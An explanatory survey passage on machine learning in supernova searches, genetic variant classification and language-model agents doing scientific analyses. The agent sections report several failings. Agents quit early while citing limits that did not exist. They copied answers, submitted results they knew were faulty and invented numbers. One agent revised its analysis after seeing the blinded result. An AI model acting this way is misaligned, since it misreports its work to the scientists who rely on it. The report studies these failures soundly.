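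Neural networks describe images more fully, but using them created a different problem. When her colleagues used a network trained on Galaxy Zoo's votes, the galaxies that volunteers had marked as odd ended up close together, but in the middle of the data, surrounded by ordinary galaxies, where a search for outliers would not find them. A newer version of Astronomaly therefore skips that search and learns what the user finds interesting from a small number of ratings.

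This saves a lot of time, but a program that learns one person's interests may overlook things that person would not recognise as important. Lochner thinks it can learn a somewhat broader sense of what is interesting and suggest objects the user had not considered, but she still regards expert judgement as necessary.

The shortage of spectra also affects these candidates. SNAD searched archived data, and supernovae usually fade within months, so the researchers could only fit models to the light curves of the new ones and name a probable type. One of them, SNAD160, brightened and faded so slowly that it may have been a pair-instability supernova, a kind of explosion that theorists have predicted for extremely massive stars but nobody has firmly confirmed. By the time the team found it, it was years old and too faint for a spectrum that could have tested the idea.

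## Genetic variants, 2015 to 2026: predictions multiply while evidence lags

A supernova fades, but a patient's DNA stays the same, so a laboratory can reconsider a genetic variant years later. Usually, though, nobody has found new evidence about it. Programs can now predict the effect of almost any change in the genome within seconds, yet laboratories still add variants of uncertain significance (VUS) to public databases much faster than they resolve them. Laboratories also need other kinds of evidence, which accumulate slowly.

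### Five categories

In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology published rules that many clinical laboratories now use to sort variants into five categories: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means about 90% certain. A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) can therefore have any probability of being harmful from 10% to 90%, as *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) notes.

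Laboratories mainly use four kinds of evidence:

- *Population frequency.* Suppose a disease that needs only one faulty copy of a gene affects 1 person in 100,000. A variant that 1 person in 1,000 carries cannot be a reliable cause of it.
- *Family data.* A variant is more suspicious if it is new in the sick child, or if the relatives who are ill carry it and the healthy ones do not.
- *Laboratory tests.* Researchers put the variant into cells, or make the altered protein, and check whether it still works.
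- *Computer predictions.* A program estimates how much damage the change does.

A patient's symptoms also count if they point to a particular gene.

The rules grade each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, and list the combinations that are enough for each category. The committee that wrote them did not use probability theory, but Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, found that 16 of the 18 combinations fit Bayes' theorem if the odds for each grade are the square of the odds for the grade below. In their example, very strong evidence has odds of 350, so strong evidence has odds of √350, or 18.7. This means that strong evidence is 18.7 times as likely to turn up if the variant is harmful as if it is harmless.

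The calculation also needs a starting probability. Tavtigian and colleagues used 0.10, because a test of a set of relevant genes might find about ten variants, of which perhaps one is the cause. The probability after seeing the evidence is

(odds × prior) / ((odds − 1) × prior + 1).

One strong piece of evidence gives a probability of pathogenicity of 1.87 / 2.77, or 0.675, so the variant remains a VUS. Adding a moderate piece multiplies the odds by 4.33, to 81, and raises the probability to 8.1 / 9, or 0.90, just enough for "likely pathogenic".

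| Grade of evidence | Odds | Points | Probability if it is the only evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 1 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 2 | 32% |
| Strong | 18.7 | 4 | 68% |
| Very strong | 350 | 8 | 97% |

Adding points is equivalent to multiplying odds, but simpler. In teaching slides, Mayo Clinic (2026) classifies a variant with 0 to 5 points as a VUS, 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic and 10 or more as pathogenic. Evidence that a variant is harmless subtracts points. Two strong pieces of evidence for harm and one strong piece against it add up to 4 points, which brings the variant back to a 68% probability of being pathogenic.

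Multiplying the odds is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two programs that learned from the same data may make the same mistake, so a laboratory that counted both would be too confident.

The professional bodies are revising the rules around the points system. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, experts from clinical laboratories classified 30 test variants using identical evidence. More than 90% of the experts agreed on whether the variant was harmful, uncertain or harmless in 28 of the 30 cases. Laboratories often have different evidence in practice, so they probably agree less.

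### Four million variants

Laboratories share their classifications in ClinVar, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. In January 2026 it held more than 4 million unique variants, and 78% of them had a classification from only one laboratory. Mighton and colleagues infer that most of these variants have probably been seen in just one person.

In July 2024, 47% of 2.9 million short variants were variants of uncertain significance (VUS), and laboratories disagreed about another 4%, according to *Using multiplexed functional data to reduce variant classification inequities in underrepresented populations* (Dawood, Fayer and colleagues, 2024). The number of VUS, 1.36 million, had roughly tripled since January 2022, when *Computational and experimental methods for classifying variants of unknown clinical significance* counted more than 400,000.

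Testing more genes has found more VUS without a matching gain in diagnoses. *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) covers 1.69 million people whom the company Invitae tested between 2014 and 2022. Most had a panel test, which reads a chosen list of genes, 79 on average. The tests found at least one VUS in 41% of these people, and only VUS in 32%. As panels covered more genes, the share of people with only VUS kept rising, but the share who received a diagnosis stayed below 20%.

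Of the VUS, 87% were *missense* variants, in which one changed letter of DNA replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. The effects of missense variants can range from no harm to severe damage, whereas a variant that cuts a protein short usually destroys it.

### How often a VUS is resolved

During the eight years of the Invitae study, the company reclassified 37,699 of its 512,983 unique VUS, or 7.3%. It moved about 80% of these to benign or likely benign, after an average of 31 months, and the rest to pathogenic or likely pathogenic, after an average of 22 months. Only about one VUS in 70 was therefore found to be harmful or likely harmful during the study. More will be resolved eventually, because many of the variants entered the records shortly before the study ended.

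A smaller sample showed a much higher rate of reclassification. According to *Impact of Variant Reclassification*, the Greenwood Genetic Center received requests to reconsider 258 variants of uncertain significance (VUS) between 2019 and 2024. It left 72% unchanged, upgraded 17% towards pathogenic and downgraded 10.5% towards benign. In the studies that Mighton and colleagues cite, by contrast, 75% to 95% of reclassified VUS moved towards benign. Doctors presumably asked the Greenwood center about variants they already suspected, which would explain the difference.

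In the Invitae data, proof that a variant was new in the patient rather than inherited most distinguished upgraded variants from those that remained uncertain. Laboratories had used this evidence more than 1,000 times as often for upgraded variants. Results from laboratory experiments were also 12 times as common for upgraded variants.

Reclassifying a variant helps patients only if they hear about it. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) compared the records of 5,158 patients at two American medical centres with ClinVar. At least 1.6% of the classifications in the records were out of date, and in 26 cases the testing laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient.

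### Why more genomes leave rare variants uncertain

Each newly sequenced genome adds previously unseen variants. The reference collection gnomAD listed more than 759 million short variants in about 76,000 genomes, or roughly 10,000 per genome. A variant's absence from such a collection is weak evidence that it is harmful, because everyone carries some variants that the collection does not include.

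Researchers need several carriers to link a variant to a disease by counting. In the *RNU4-2* study, all 46 people with the extra letter were patients. Patients made up 21% of everyone compared, so the probability of this happening by chance is 0.21⁴⁶, or about 1 in 10³¹. With only one carrier, the probability would have been 21%, which is not evidence of a link. With two, it would have been 4%, still far too high when researchers are testing thousands of variants at once.

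The *RNU4-2* change is unusual because it keeps arising anew in unrelated families. Most variants are much rarer. The genome has about 9 billion possible single-letter changes (3 billion positions with three alternatives each), and a child is born with about 70 new ones. When a disorder is so severe that people who have it rarely have children, nearly every case is a new mutation. An average change that causes such a disorder would have 0.8 carriers among 100 million sequenced people, and only about 60 if everyone alive were sequenced.

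Relatives give only limited evidence that a variant causes a disease. A child inherits a particular variant from a carrier parent half the time, so each additional sick relative who has it roughly doubles the odds that it is the cause. Three such relatives multiply the odds by about 8, which counts as between moderate and strong evidence. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% means multiplying the odds by 81, which would take seven such relatives, more than most families have.

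More sequencing does help to quickly rule out variants as causes of disease when they turn out to be common in healthy people, especially in populations that researchers have neglected. Invitae found a VUS in about one in 46 genes it sequenced in Pacific Islanders, compared with one in 71 in Ashkenazi Jews, whose variants are better documented.

Sequencing a patient's parents also helps, because it shows which variants are new. In *The landscape of reported VUS*, Rehm, Alaimo and Aradhya found that 18.9% of tests that included both parents were inconclusive, compared with 27.6% of other tests. Sequencing the whole genome instead of only the protein-coding parts, which make up about 2% of it, made no significant difference (22.2% and 22.6% inconclusive).

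### Predicting the effect of a change

Most predictors use evidence from evolution. If a position in a protein has the same amino acid in humans, mice and fish, changes there probably harmed the animals that had them, so those animals left fewer descendants. Newer programs learn such patterns from millions of sequences without labels showing which positions matter.

Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, published in 2023, is a modified version of the company's protein-structure program AlphaFold. DeepMind first trained it to predict hidden amino acids in proteins from many species, then to separate variants that are common in humans and other primates, which are mostly harmless, from variants that nobody has observed. The unobserved variants are a rough substitute for harmful ones, since many of them are harmless. AlphaMissense gave each of 71 million possible missense variants a score between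 0 and 1, and labelled 32% likely pathogenic and 57% likely benign.

Missense variants make up only a small part of the possible changes, because about 98% of the genome does not code for proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, is designed mainly for the non-coding part. It takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given type of cell and where the cell cuts and rejoins the RNA. Researchers score a variant by comparing the program's predictions for the original and altered sequences. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best earlier models in nearly all of 26 tests of variant effects.

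AlphaGenome might predict that a variant reduces a gene's activity in liver cells by 30%, but it does not predict whether that reduction causes disease. A doctor would need other evidence to know that. DeepMind has not validated the model for clinical use.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, works more like a language model. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA from about 9 trillion letters of genomes across all forms of life. Its score for a variant is

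log(probability of the sequence with the variant / probability of the original sequence).

A strongly negative score means that the altered sequence looks unlike anything that has survived evolution. Evo 2 can score changes anywhere in the genome without needing examples of harmful variants. On missense variants it did worse than specialised protein models such as AlphaMissense. It did very well on variants of *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast cancer, after its developers trained an additional small classifier on laboratory measurements of that gene.

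Scores from these programs are hard to compare between genes, because a variant may badly damage a protein that people can live without. popEVE, which researchers at Harvard Medical School and in Barcelona published in 2025, combines evolutionary scores with data on how much variation healthy people have in each gene to put all genes on one scale. When the researchers applied it to families of children with severe developmental disorders, it pointed to 123 genes that nobody had previously linked to such disorders. Each gene needed further evidence, such as a second patient with the same symptoms.

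### How much a prediction counts

The 2015 rules allowed a computer prediction to count only as supporting evidence, worth one point. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), an American programme that refines the rules, later allowed very high scores from some prediction tools to count as strong evidence.

In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) tested three newer tools, including AlphaMissense. Using variants that laboratories had already classified, they estimated how likely a variant near each score was to be harmful. AlphaMissense's developers had called every variant scoring above 0.564 likely pathogenic, but on this test a score must reach 0.792 to count even as supporting evidence, 0.906 for moderate and 0.990 for strong.

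The gap arises partly because harmful variants are uncommon. Bergquist and colleagues estimated that about 4.4% of missense variants in the general population are harmful, but AlphaMissense gave 12.5% a score high enough to count as some evidence of harm. Even if it had caught every harmful variant, nearly two thirds of those it flagged would have been harmless. Every other program in the comparison flagged a larger share.

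In the worked example, a strong prediction alone takes a variant from 10% to 68%. A laboratory needs at least moderate evidence of another kind to reach 90%. Bergquist and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect more of a program, since no kind of evidence is enough by itself except evidence that a variant is too common to cause the disease. ClinGen also tells laboratories to choose one program in advance, which prevents them from trying several and reporting the most convenient score.

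The draft of the new rules may give predictions more weight. In the pilot by Biesecker and colleagues, one missense variant reached 8 points, enough to be classified as likely pathogenic, on what the poster calls "Predict data only". The poster does not define this term, which may cover more than software scores. Another variant was classified as likely benign on a single negative point from the same kind of evidence. All the curators reached that classification by following the rules, but 42% disagreed with it. ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* describes the rules as a draft that is not for clinical use.

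Predictions already make a large difference at one company, Invitae. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* describes the points system that Invitae developed, which laboratory staff have used to classify 2.6 million variants from 5.5 million patients. In a simulation, removing the criteria that rely on AI changed the category of 129,459 of 615,341 recent classifications (21%). AI evidence therefore seems to decide about a fifth of classifications there, usually together with other kinds of evidence. The paper also reports that complete reversals fell from 0.45% under an early version to 0.011% under the latest, but the comparison favours the latest version because there has been less time to overturn its results. The data also come from the system's developers.

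### Thousands of variants in one experiment

Researchers traditionally tested variants one at a time, often after a patient had turned up with one. A *multiplexed assay* tests thousands together, including variants that no doctor has yet seen. The experiment on 539 variants of *RNU4-2* was a small one. A protein of 500 amino acids has 9,500 possible single substitutions, because each amino acid could change into any of 19 others. The method works as follows:

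1. Researchers make DNA containing every possible single change in a gene or part of a gene.
2. They introduce the variants into human cells, usually one per cell, with thousands of cells for each variant.
3. They let the cells grow for some days, or make the protein fluorescent and sort the cells by brightness.
4. They sequence the DNA of the cells and count how often each variant appears.

If the cells need the gene to grow, those with a damaging variant become rarer. The score is

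log₂(share of cells with the variant at the end / share at the start).

A variant found in 1 in 1,000 cells at the start and 1 in 8,000 at the end scores −3. A harmless variant scores about 0.

Cheap sequencing has sped up this kind of confirmation because a sequencing machine does the counting. Reading each of 10,000 variants 300 times before and after growth, in three repeats, means sequencing 18 million fragments. That is about a fiftieth of the sequencing for one human genome, or roughly $10 at 2022 prices. A real order would cost more, but the main expenses are staff, making the variants, growing the cells and, above all, devising a test that suits the gene.

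The need for a suitable test limits how many genes the method can cover. Dawood and colleagues list 4,640 known disease genes, but only 694 are essential for the growth of a cell line commonly used for these experiments. Another method, which measures how much protein the cells contain, was a high priority for 394 of them. Even if the two groups did not overlap, they would make up only 23% of the total. In August 2023 a register of planned and current experiments listed 110 genes. The public database MaveDB held more than 7 million measurements by the end of 2024, but many were repeated tests of the same genes or tests of proteins from other species.

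Where assays exist, they resolve many variants. Dawood and colleagues cite studies in which assay results led to new classifications for 50% of the VUS considered in *BRCA1*, 69% in *TP53*, 75% in *MSH2* and 93% in *DDX3X*. These shares are many times Invitae's 7.3%. But *BRCA1* and *TP53* are among the best-studied genes in medicine, so laboratories had plenty of other evidence to combine with the assay results.

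The percentages also count variants, not patients, and some patients have received updated results. In the Invitae study, 163,977 people had a VUS that the company reclassified on evidence of any kind, and for 17,206 of them the variant was reclassified as harmful or probably harmful.

Assays also help people who are poorly represented in the databases, because researchers test every variant regardless of who carries it. In American data from nearly 421,000 people, Dawood and colleagues found more VUS among those without European ancestry. The assays resolved a larger share of the VUS in that group, which made up for the difference. Population frequencies and computer predictions did not benefit the two groups equally.

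### What an assay can get wrong

An assay must itself be tested on variants that laboratories have already classified, to see whether it gives the right results. Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, calculated that without a detailed statistical analysis, an assay needs at least 11 such variants, harmful and harmless together, for its results to count as moderate evidence. Moderate evidence alone raises the probability that a variant is harmful only from 10% to 32%. Many genes have fewer than 11 classified variants, often including those for which doctors most need an assay. Researchers at a 2023 meeting on multiplexed assays complained of this circularity, according to the *Workshop report*.

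A normal result can also be misleading. A protein may have several functions, and the experiment may measure only one. Researchers also often use a copy of the gene without the parts that a cell normally cuts out, so the experiment cannot show whether the variant disrupts the cutting. Calhoun, Dawood and colleagues (2026), in *Combining multiplexed functional data to improve variant classification*, reduced the first problem by combining several experiments on the same gene, such as five for *TP53*. A program trained on all the results generally classified variants better than any single experiment.

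### Will models replace the assays?

In 2020 the US National Human Genome Research Institute forecast that by 2030 doctors would be able to predict the medical relevance of any variant, making the term VUS obsolete. *Will variants of uncertain significance still exist in 2030?* (2024) argues that many, if not most, VUS in protein-coding regions will be resolved by then, in large part because of better classification standards. The researchers at the 2023 meeting were more sceptical, and 34 of the 39 who voted disagreed that the term would be obsolete even by 2033.

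Models are faster than experiments and cover more variants. AlphaMissense scored every possible missense variant in nearly all human proteins at once, while experimenters have to work gene by gene and have no suitable test for many genes. A high-scoring prediction can already count as much as a laboratory test. If models keep improving, laboratories might skip most experiments.

But the models also depend on experiments. AlphaGenome learned from laboratory measurements of gene activity, and Evo 2's best results on *BRCA1* came after training on a multiplexed assay. Dawood and colleagues want more assays partly because existing training data come disproportionately from people of European ancestry.

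The calibration results also suggest that larger models alone will not solve the problem. Bergquist and colleagues found that AlphaMissense and the two other new programs were at best modestly better than older ones such as REVEL, from 2016. This may be because all of them draw largely on the same record of evolution. Bergquist and colleagues are more hopeful, because the new programs were the first versions of their type and because few of the test variants had very high scores, which made differences in that range hard to measure.

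Even a perfect model of the protein would leave some uncertainty, because many people with a damaging variant in a cancer gene never develop cancer. To find out how many do, researchers have to follow carriers over time, and neither models nor experiments on cells can speed up that work.

The dispute depends largely on whether a model trained on assays of some genes can predict the results for other genes. Researchers can test this by leaving whole genes out of the training data and comparing the model's predictions for variants in those genes with laboratory measurements. They will need assays of many different kinds of gene to do this, but if the predictions are accurate across them, there will be little reason to test all 4,640 disease genes in the laboratory.

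## Language-model agents take on the analysis, 2024 to 2026

Each program that scientists have used to sort supernovae, collisions or genetic variants does one job. People wrote the code that connected these programs, repaired it when it broke, fitted models to the output and drafted the papers. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) notes that automation in particle physics still dealt mostly with separate tasks and did little to coordinate a whole analysis. According to *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), collider physicists spend a large fraction of their research time maintaining long chains of software, tracing settings, debugging and repeating checks, rather than drawing conclusions about physics.

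An *agent* can do this work. It is a language model, a program that has learned to continue a text, connected to a computer. The model receives a goal and writes a command or some code. The computer runs it and adds the output, including any error messages, to the text. The model then writes the next command, and so on until it submits an answer. One agent can therefore download data, fit a curve and draft a report. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that in 2024 agents could complete tasks that take people minutes, and in 2026 tasks that take people 16 hours or more. Those estimates come mostly from software work, so scientists have built separate tests for research.

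### A collider analysis in ten hours

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues gave Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, archived collider data from CMS and from ALEPH, a detector at the collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000. Each of six analyses started from a short prompt that specified the measurement and the location of the data. The agent also had general instructions on how physicists conduct an analysis and, for the ALEPH data, a searchable collection of the experiment's papers. It chose which events to use, estimated the background, calculated the uncertainties and wrote a report.

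Further copies of the model reviewed the work and had to approve each stage before the next could begin. The agent also had to work "blind", without looking at the data in the region where the signal should appear. Physicists do this so that they cannot adjust an analysis until it gives the answer they expect. After a test on 10% of the hidden data, the agent stopped and waited for a physicist to approve the full result. A physicist can spend years on one analysis, but the agent took about ten hours for each, including waits whenever the $200-a-month subscription reached its usage limit.

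Eight of the nine results that the physicists could compare with published values agreed to within two sigma. The ninth, the width of the Z boson (the spread of energies at which it forms), was 3.4 sigma too low. In a set of nine comparisons, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. In its report, the agent explained that it had not fully corrected for a selection that kept different shares of the events at different collision energies. The error was easy to see because ALEPH had published its own value.

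Agreement within two sigma means little if sigma is large. For Higgs bosons that decay into tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron, the agent found 1.20 ± 1.13 times the predicted rate, while CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41. The agent's result is only about one sigma from zero, so on its own it would not show that these decays happen. Its uncertainty is large partly because CMS had released only some of its data. Moreno and colleagues estimate that with the full data, better simulations and CMS's calibrations, the uncertainty would still have been about 0.65, and they attribute the remaining difference from CMS's 0.41 to the design of the analysis. If that uncertainty were purely statistical, the agent would need about 2.5 times as much data as CMS to match its precision.

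Those were single runs of one system. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Collider-Bench*, compared six agents in May 2026 on ten tasks from four CMS searches for new particles. The agent had to simulate a hypothetical particle and predict how many of its events would pass the published selection in each column of a graph. Each agent had 2.5 hours and three attempts at every task. For comparison, a physicist did the same tasks with an agent as an assistant. The error was

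*d* = √(sum of (predicted − published)² / sum of published²),

and an agent passed if *d* was below 0.33, the physicist's worst result on any of the ten tasks. A prediction that is 50% too high in every column has the right shape, but its *d* is 0.5, so it fails. Even the best agents passed only some of the tasks, and none reliably matched the physicist.

The agents usually got the shape of the graph right and the total wrong. The total is

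events = production rate × amount of data × share of decays of the right kind × share that pass the selection.

Agents sometimes used the production rate for a particle of the wrong mass, or calculated the right rate and then failed to apply it. The resulting graphs looked plausible, but their totals could be wrong by a large factor.

Agents may also help with the search for unforeseen particles. Moreno and colleagues report that the agents in *Agents of Discovery*, working on simulated collisions from a public contest, combined a search for peaks with a trained classifier without being told to, much as CMS physicists had done. This is encouraging for analysing the 740 million events that CMS's anomaly triggers saved, although a signal had been planted in the contest data and the CMS events may not contain one.

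### Repeating published astronomy

Astronomers often work entirely with archived data, so their research is easy to turn into a test. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025) divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the original paper. The easiest take an expert a few minutes, such as counting the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions. The hardest take several weeks, such as rebuilding a program that calculates the gravity between simulated particles.

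The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22% on average and 39% when only its best attempts counted, but a scientist doing new research would not know which attempt was best. Agents often gave up early, citing computing limits that did not actually prevent them from continuing. The best model typically worked for 40 minutes, although the test allowed six hours. Agents also replaced difficult methods with simpler ones, a mistake that experts could spot but other readers might miss. The researchers had removed the answers from the papers, and when they put the answers back, some agents copied them.

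Scores from 2025 are now out of date, and later work suggests that some of the failures were due to incomplete descriptions in the papers. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents retrace 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. In 11 of them, the published description left open at least one choice that could affect the result.

They then examined in detail a fourteenth paper, which reports that a population of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way extends over about 2.7 kiloparsecs (8,800 light years). The agents confirmed that the stars are concentrated there but could not reproduce the extent. They also counted nearly 30,000 stars, compared with 18,000 to 20,000 in the paper.

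One difficulty was the distances. The Gaia satellite measures a star's *parallax*, its tiny apparent shift as the Earth goes round the Sun, and

distance in kiloparsecs = 1 / parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond.

A star 8 kiloparsecs away has a parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds. Gaia's parallaxes are slightly too small, and adding a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds gives 0.145, which reduces the calculated distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs. The paper mentions this correction, but the agents read it without realising that it affected the later calculation.

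The researchers then had the agents run every combination of three ways to choose the stars, two ways to treat the crowded plane of the galaxy, and the correction on or off. The 12 combinations gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one came close to the published value of 2.7. The agents did not aim for that value, but an agent that did could have run all 12 and reported only the one that matched, which would have looked like a perfect reproduction.

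Wang and colleagues' preprint is unfinished and still has a blank where the models' names should be. It shows only that the papers are incomplete for a reader without an astronomer's background knowledge, since experienced astronomers would probably have made many of the unstated choices correctly.

### Half of a biology study

Koch and colleagues published BixBench3, the most demanding of the biology tests, in August 2026. An agent receives the raw data from one of 20 published studies and must reproduce the tables and other files that the original scientists produced. There are 138 of these files across the 20 studies. A file passes if it is close enough to the published one to support the same biological conclusion, a standard the researchers set with the help of experts.

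The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%, and models from three other companies scored 46% or 47%. Single steps of these analyses are comparable to tasks in BixBench, the test's predecessor, that had challenged models a year earlier. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Spending more did not reliably help, because the weakest runs often stopped too soon or repeated a command that kept failing.

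Agents did much worse on large data sets, scoring 37% on average when the raw data was under 50 gigabytes and 10% when it exceeded 100. Long jobs give early mistakes more time to spread, which may explain part of the difference. The largest data set was 241 gigabytes, smaller than the aligned fragments of a single human genome.

Koch and colleagues class only one of the 20 tasks as genomics, while 16 concern which genes are active in cells. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would interpret a patient's variants. The agents also had a lot of help, because the prompt stated the research question and named the software, settings and comparisons to use.

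### The newest models

Terminal-Bench, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, released a wider test in August 2026. Scientists proposed 920 workflows from their own research, and reviewers accepted 70. Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%. Claude Opus 4.8, which Moreno and colleagues used for their six analyses, completed 10.5%. The scores are low partly because the reviewers chose tasks that the newest models found hard. That choice is a weaker explanation for the nearly threefold gain between the two Claude models, because both did the same tasks.

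*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests still newer models on reproducing papers from several disciplines. Across ten models, the average score for partial progress was 49%, but only 8.6% of attempts reproduced a paper completely.

| Model | Complete reproductions | Modelling score | Execution score | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 72.7 | 69.4 | 52.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.9% | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.1 |
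| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7% | 69.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5% | 67.0 | 67.2 | 47.8 |

All four models did worst on validation. GPT-6 Astra's largest gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was also on validation, at 7.5 points, compared with 2.9 for modelling and a slight loss on execution. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results do not suggest that validation has stopped improving.

### A program that points the telescope

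Machine-learning systems have also begun to operate instruments. Astronomers at a large telescope must keep deciding which target suits the current moonlight, cloud and turbulence, and a bad choice produces blurred or washed-out images. According to Universe Today, Alex Drlica-Wagner of Fermilab, Aravindan Vijayaraghavan of Northwestern University and their colleagues trained a neural network to make these decisions for the 4-metre Blanco telescope in Chile. The network was built for this one task and is not a language-model agent.

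A neural network learned to schedule a telescope from years of records from the Dark Energy Survey, which had used the same telescope. Given the telescope's current position, the network predicted where the astronomers had pointed it next, and was adjusted when it was wrong. Nobody gave it rules about the Moon or the weather. In the spring and summer of 2026 it scheduled two real observing campaigns, changing its plans as conditions changed.

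The team judges that the scheduler did about as well as a person. A network trained to imitate astronomers is unlikely to outperform them, so the next aim, finding strategies that people would not try, will require another measure of success, such as image quality. Even a scheduler no better than a person would be useful when the Rubin Observatory's alerts arrive, because it can react at any hour.

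### What the agents leave to people

People chose the question in all of these tests. One of Moreno and colleagues' analyses may have produced a new result. It maps the angles and momenta at which a quark gives off gluons as it turns into a jet, which nobody had measured in collisions of electrons and positrons. The agent did the analysis, but its prompt contained the quantity to measure, the method for calculating it and the claim that this would be the first such measurement. Moreno and colleagues find that agents follow established strategies well but are unreliable at inventing new ones. In the case study *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, the agent went on to an open question, but again a person had posed it.

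Systematic errors, which push every measurement the same way, are harder to delegate. Agents are good at listing the sources of such errors that earlier papers considered, but worse at acting on a problem they have found. Moreno and colleagues call this weakness the most characteristic feature of the agents' work. Faroughy and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent noticed that its simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and corrected the code. The new run did not finish in time, so the agent submitted the numbers from the faulty one.

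The agent's Higgs result has a subtler problem. When the agent first saw the full data, it measured a rate 0.34 ± 1.20 times the predicted one. It then replaced a rough assumption about the main background with a direct measurement, which it had made earlier but not used in the fit, and the result moved to 1.20 ± 1.13. The second version is probably better, and the change is small compared with the uncertainty. But the agent made the improvement after seeing an answer that looked too low, which blind analysis is meant to prevent. A person has to decide whether to accept such a change.

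Other mistakes made the results look stronger than they were. One of the agent's tests of how well its model fitted the data had a programming error that made every fit seem nearly perfect. The agent later replaced it with a standard test. In the analysis of quarks and gluons, a first draft included the claim that the data ruled out the usual simulation programs. A reviewer agent traced the claim to an oversimplified treatment of the uncertainties and required a revision.

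Some agents made up results. Faroughy and colleagues had another language model read the records of 364 runs, and it flagged 6% as containing invented numbers, such as values typed into the code instead of computed by a simulation. Most of these runs came from smaller, cheaper models, and almost none came from the strongest.

Automated review catches real errors, but it may miss mistakes that the reviewer shares with the author. Moreno and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, for the agent that did the work, the agents that criticised it and the agent that settled disagreements. If the model misunderstands some physics, every copy may approve the mistake. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by using at least two different models and having an expert review the problems they found.

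### How long checking takes

Moreno and colleagues used the version history of each analysis to separate the agent's working time from the time physicists spent on review after they had approved the full result. The record understates the work a proper check requires, because it stops when work on the short paper begins and because the physicists did not check every analysis as thoroughly as they would their own publications. They examined two of the six closely. If each analysis takes ten hours, one subscription running continuously could produce about 70 a month.

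Large collaborations already have people review each new result in three or four rounds. Moreno and colleagues expect agents to speed up the early rounds and let people concentrate on the difficult questions. They insist that physicists must approve the final result and take responsibility for its mistakes, and warn that a subtly wrong analysis that looks right may be more dangerous than no analysis. They expect that if agents cut the technical work from years to months, physicists' ideas and time for review will become the main limits on progress.

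### More analyses, or more findings?

Most of what agents have produced in these fields repeats work that people had already done, because scientists need known answers to test them. Moreno and colleagues present only one of their six analyses as new, and they describe it as a candidate that others should verify. Koch and colleagues mention seven discoveries by Kosmos, an agent from their own company, in fields from materials science to statistical genetics. Three of these independently reproduced findings that people had already made but had not published or had released only as preprints. These three are good evidence that the agent can reach correct conclusions, but they added little that was new.

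Counting papers would not settle the question, because agents also make papers easier to write. *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay Iyer wrote with another research assistant, cites an estimate that language models contributed to roughly 10% of papers across 300 journals. About 3.4 million scientific papers appeared in 2025, and peer review took more than 100 days on average. These figures cover all of science. The essay warns that authors will submit more papers, exhausted reviewers will make more mistakes, and those mistakes will encourage authors to submit weaker work. An automated tool can already return comments on a paper in 20 to 40 minutes for $50, but if it halves the time each review takes while submissions triple, reviewers will still have more to do.

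There is a strong case that the remaining gaps in analysis will close quickly. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) describes agents in nuclear and particle physics as moving from proof of concept to working pipelines within 2025 and 2026, though it predicts they will work alongside physicists rather than replace them. The threefold gain on Terminal-Bench's tasks also suggests rapid progress. Checking is improving too, since agents now catch some of their own errors and one another's.

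But the tests measure checking only when the answer is already known. Comparison with published values revealed the error in the Z boson's width and the wrong totals in Collider-Bench. There is no published value to compare with the quark and gluon measurement, and its largest uncertainty, about 3%, comes from a correction that physicists would normally test by repeating it with a second simulation. The ALEPH archive has only one simulation of the full detector, and repeating the analysis with a faster agent would not provide a second.

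## Where AI would stop speeding up science: the competing answers

Writers on AI and science disagree about how soon research will reach limits that faster analysis cannot remove. Some expect the speed-up to end at the point where results have to be confirmed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects biology to make decades' worth of progress before it reaches such limits. Economists who study growth look for the limit in whichever task machines do worst, and some mathematicians think people's understanding will fall behind the results.

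### Cheap ideas and slow tests

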